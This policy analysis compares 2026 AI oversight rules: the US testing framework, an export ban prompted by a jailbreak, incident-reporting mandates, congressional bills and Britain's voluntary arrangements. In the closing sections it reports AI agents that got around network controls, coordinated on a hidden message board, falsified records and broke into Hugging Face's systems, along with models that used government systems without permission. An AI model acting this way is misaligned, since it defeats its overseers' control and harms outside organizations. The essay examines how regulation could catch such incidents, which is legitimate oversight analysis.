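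Under the framework, a developer may give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, this period comes before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners". The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days, though people often describe the period as 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14. Thirty days is about as long as the EU's 20 business days, but it is a maximum.

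The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners, against Anthropic's new models. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models and restored them on 1 July. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer reports that a jailbreak found by Amazon apparently prompted the decision, and criticizes the government for using neither a formal test nor an agreed threshold. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June, under pressure from the administration, that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted.

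The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore describes the framework as voluntary in name only. That seems right for the largest developers, since few companies would refuse a request from a government that has just taken a competitor's product off the market. The government may gain access that no evaluator could get by asking. But a developer that sees a single jailbreak report lead to a ban will be more careful about what it puts in writing, and its rivals will be more hesitant to tell anyone about a weakness.

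### An accord and an order to report

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

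The companies have since agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could still be useful if it is allowed to look at internal models and report to the board without the executives' approval.

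The White House has also told AI companies to report incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had used government and other systems without permission, in incidents that included the mistaken visa applications and a false tip to Philadelphia police about a murder. It had discovered them in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, announced that all such companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models".

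This reporting mandate is broader than either state law, because it doesn't depend on deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The task force also expected Anthropic to inform the public and the affected organizations. But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) found no stated penalty or means of enforcement. The statement also doesn't define "incident", so a company can't tell whether an agent that leaves odd notes for other agents has caused one.

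### Can government testing add secrecy?

The administration finished its framework around the start of August and has not published it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others asked Trump in a coalition letter to release it in September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had already requested the text, the list of trusted partners and the legal authority for the program, and sued. On 30 October the government refused to release anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), it withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages. One was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that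 the refusal came despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

Keeping the tests secret is sensible for the same reasons that outside evaluators hide theirs from developers. Whether to keep secret the score at which a model becomes "covered" is less clear, though a developer that knew the score could aim just below it.

The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker. An attacker gains little from knowing who decides, how long a review takes or how a company can appeal, and outsiders need those facts to judge whether the system works. According to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, companies are confused even about the trusted-partner program that many of them want to join.

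Classification could also prevent a developer's own staff from learning about a hazard. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* notes that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance. If government testers found that a model could do something dangerous, they might be able to tell only a few cleared people at the company. The engineers who monitor the model every day would then not know what to look for, much like the staff at Oak Ridge before Feynman's visit. The testers could avoid this by pairing each classified result with an unclassified warning detailed enough for the engineers to act on.

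The Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If political officials see the results first and the public never sees them, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the White House wanted it released.

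Government testing can be more open than this. Britain's AI Security Institute handles equally sensitive models, and it has published its findings on evaluation awareness and an account of the changes it made after one of its own tests went wrong.

### Britain's voluntary arrangements

The institute is not a regulator, and no British law requires a developer to give it a model, tell it about an incident or wait for its results. Its access depends on agreements with the companies and on what it can offer them, including skilled testers, government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and a respected opinion.

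That has been enough to get the institute pre-release models without safeguards, access that many regulators would like to have. It also meant that Anthropic could leave the institute out of testing for Mythos 5.1 without breaking any law. The institute can decide what to publish about its own work, but it agrees to protect developers' secrets. A company that disliked its reports could stop sending it models.

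### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals in Congress for a permanent system. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could require |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
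| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Its approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, human oversight and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would expand evaluators' access the most. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release, so they could examine research models that a company never meant to sell. The law would also place them inside the company, whereas today's embedded evaluators need an invitation. A licensing system like MONITOR's has more force at release, but it would not cover models that are never released.

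The independent organizations in the other two bills could bring more varied expertise than one government team, and they would not answer to the White House. Their value would depend on who chose and paid them. A verifier that the developer could replace next year would have much the same problem as METR has now, and would also be tempted to protect its fee.

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, government evaluators might not arrive until September 2028.

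### Would any rule have covered the May warnings?

By about 26 May 2026, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the improvised message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. The table shows which rules would have required OpenAI to tell someone outside the company, assuming it discovered the problem that day.

| Rule | In force that day? | Did it require a report? | Deadline if it had applied |
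|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident report | Yes | Probably not | 10 June |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | Yes | Only if a risk assessment included the signals | The next summary, up to three months later |
| RAISE Act | No | Probably not, even if in force | 29 May, if OpenAI had decided at once that it was an incident |
| EU Code | Yes, but the Commission could not yet enforce it | No | 31 May, if it had been a serious cybersecurity breach |
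| Federal order and framework | No | No, because they concern access before release | None |
| White House statement of October | No | Perhaps, since "incident" has no definition | Immediately |
| British arrangements | Yes, but voluntary | No | None |

SB 53 came closest to applying, but only its clause on deception could have applied, because nobody had died and no catastrophe had occurred. The agents had got around OpenAI's controls, apparently outside any test designed to make them do so. But they wrote their notes openly, and getting around a network restriction isn't clearly deception. OpenAI could also have argued that a message board did not demonstrate a materially greater risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Most lawyers would probably have agreed, given what the team knew in May.

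Better evidence of deception came in August, when the outside investigators discovered that agents had falsified parts of their records. Even the break-in at Hugging Face does not clearly qualify under SB 53, since nothing suggests that it caused damage on the scale the law requires. If it did qualify, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after tracing the attack to its own agents. The company told the public about the attack on 21 July.

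The internal-use summary might have disclosed the message board sooner, but only if the people who wrote it knew about the board. A summary is due every three months, and the agents entered Hugging Face's systems 46 days after 26 May. The schedule is not known, so there is about an even chance that a summary was due between those dates.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have fit better. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 72-hour deadline also started when a company learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so the company could not delay the deadline by putting off its decision. OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk had increased, but it would have had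 to consider the question by 29 May. GovAI's proposal to require reports of near misses would remove most of that dispute.

A report under SB 53 on 10 June would have given California's emergency office a month's notice. The office would have needed someone who understood why agents that share notes are dangerous. It has no general power to stop a training run, but it could have passed the report to other state agencies or the federal government. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had not yet attacked.
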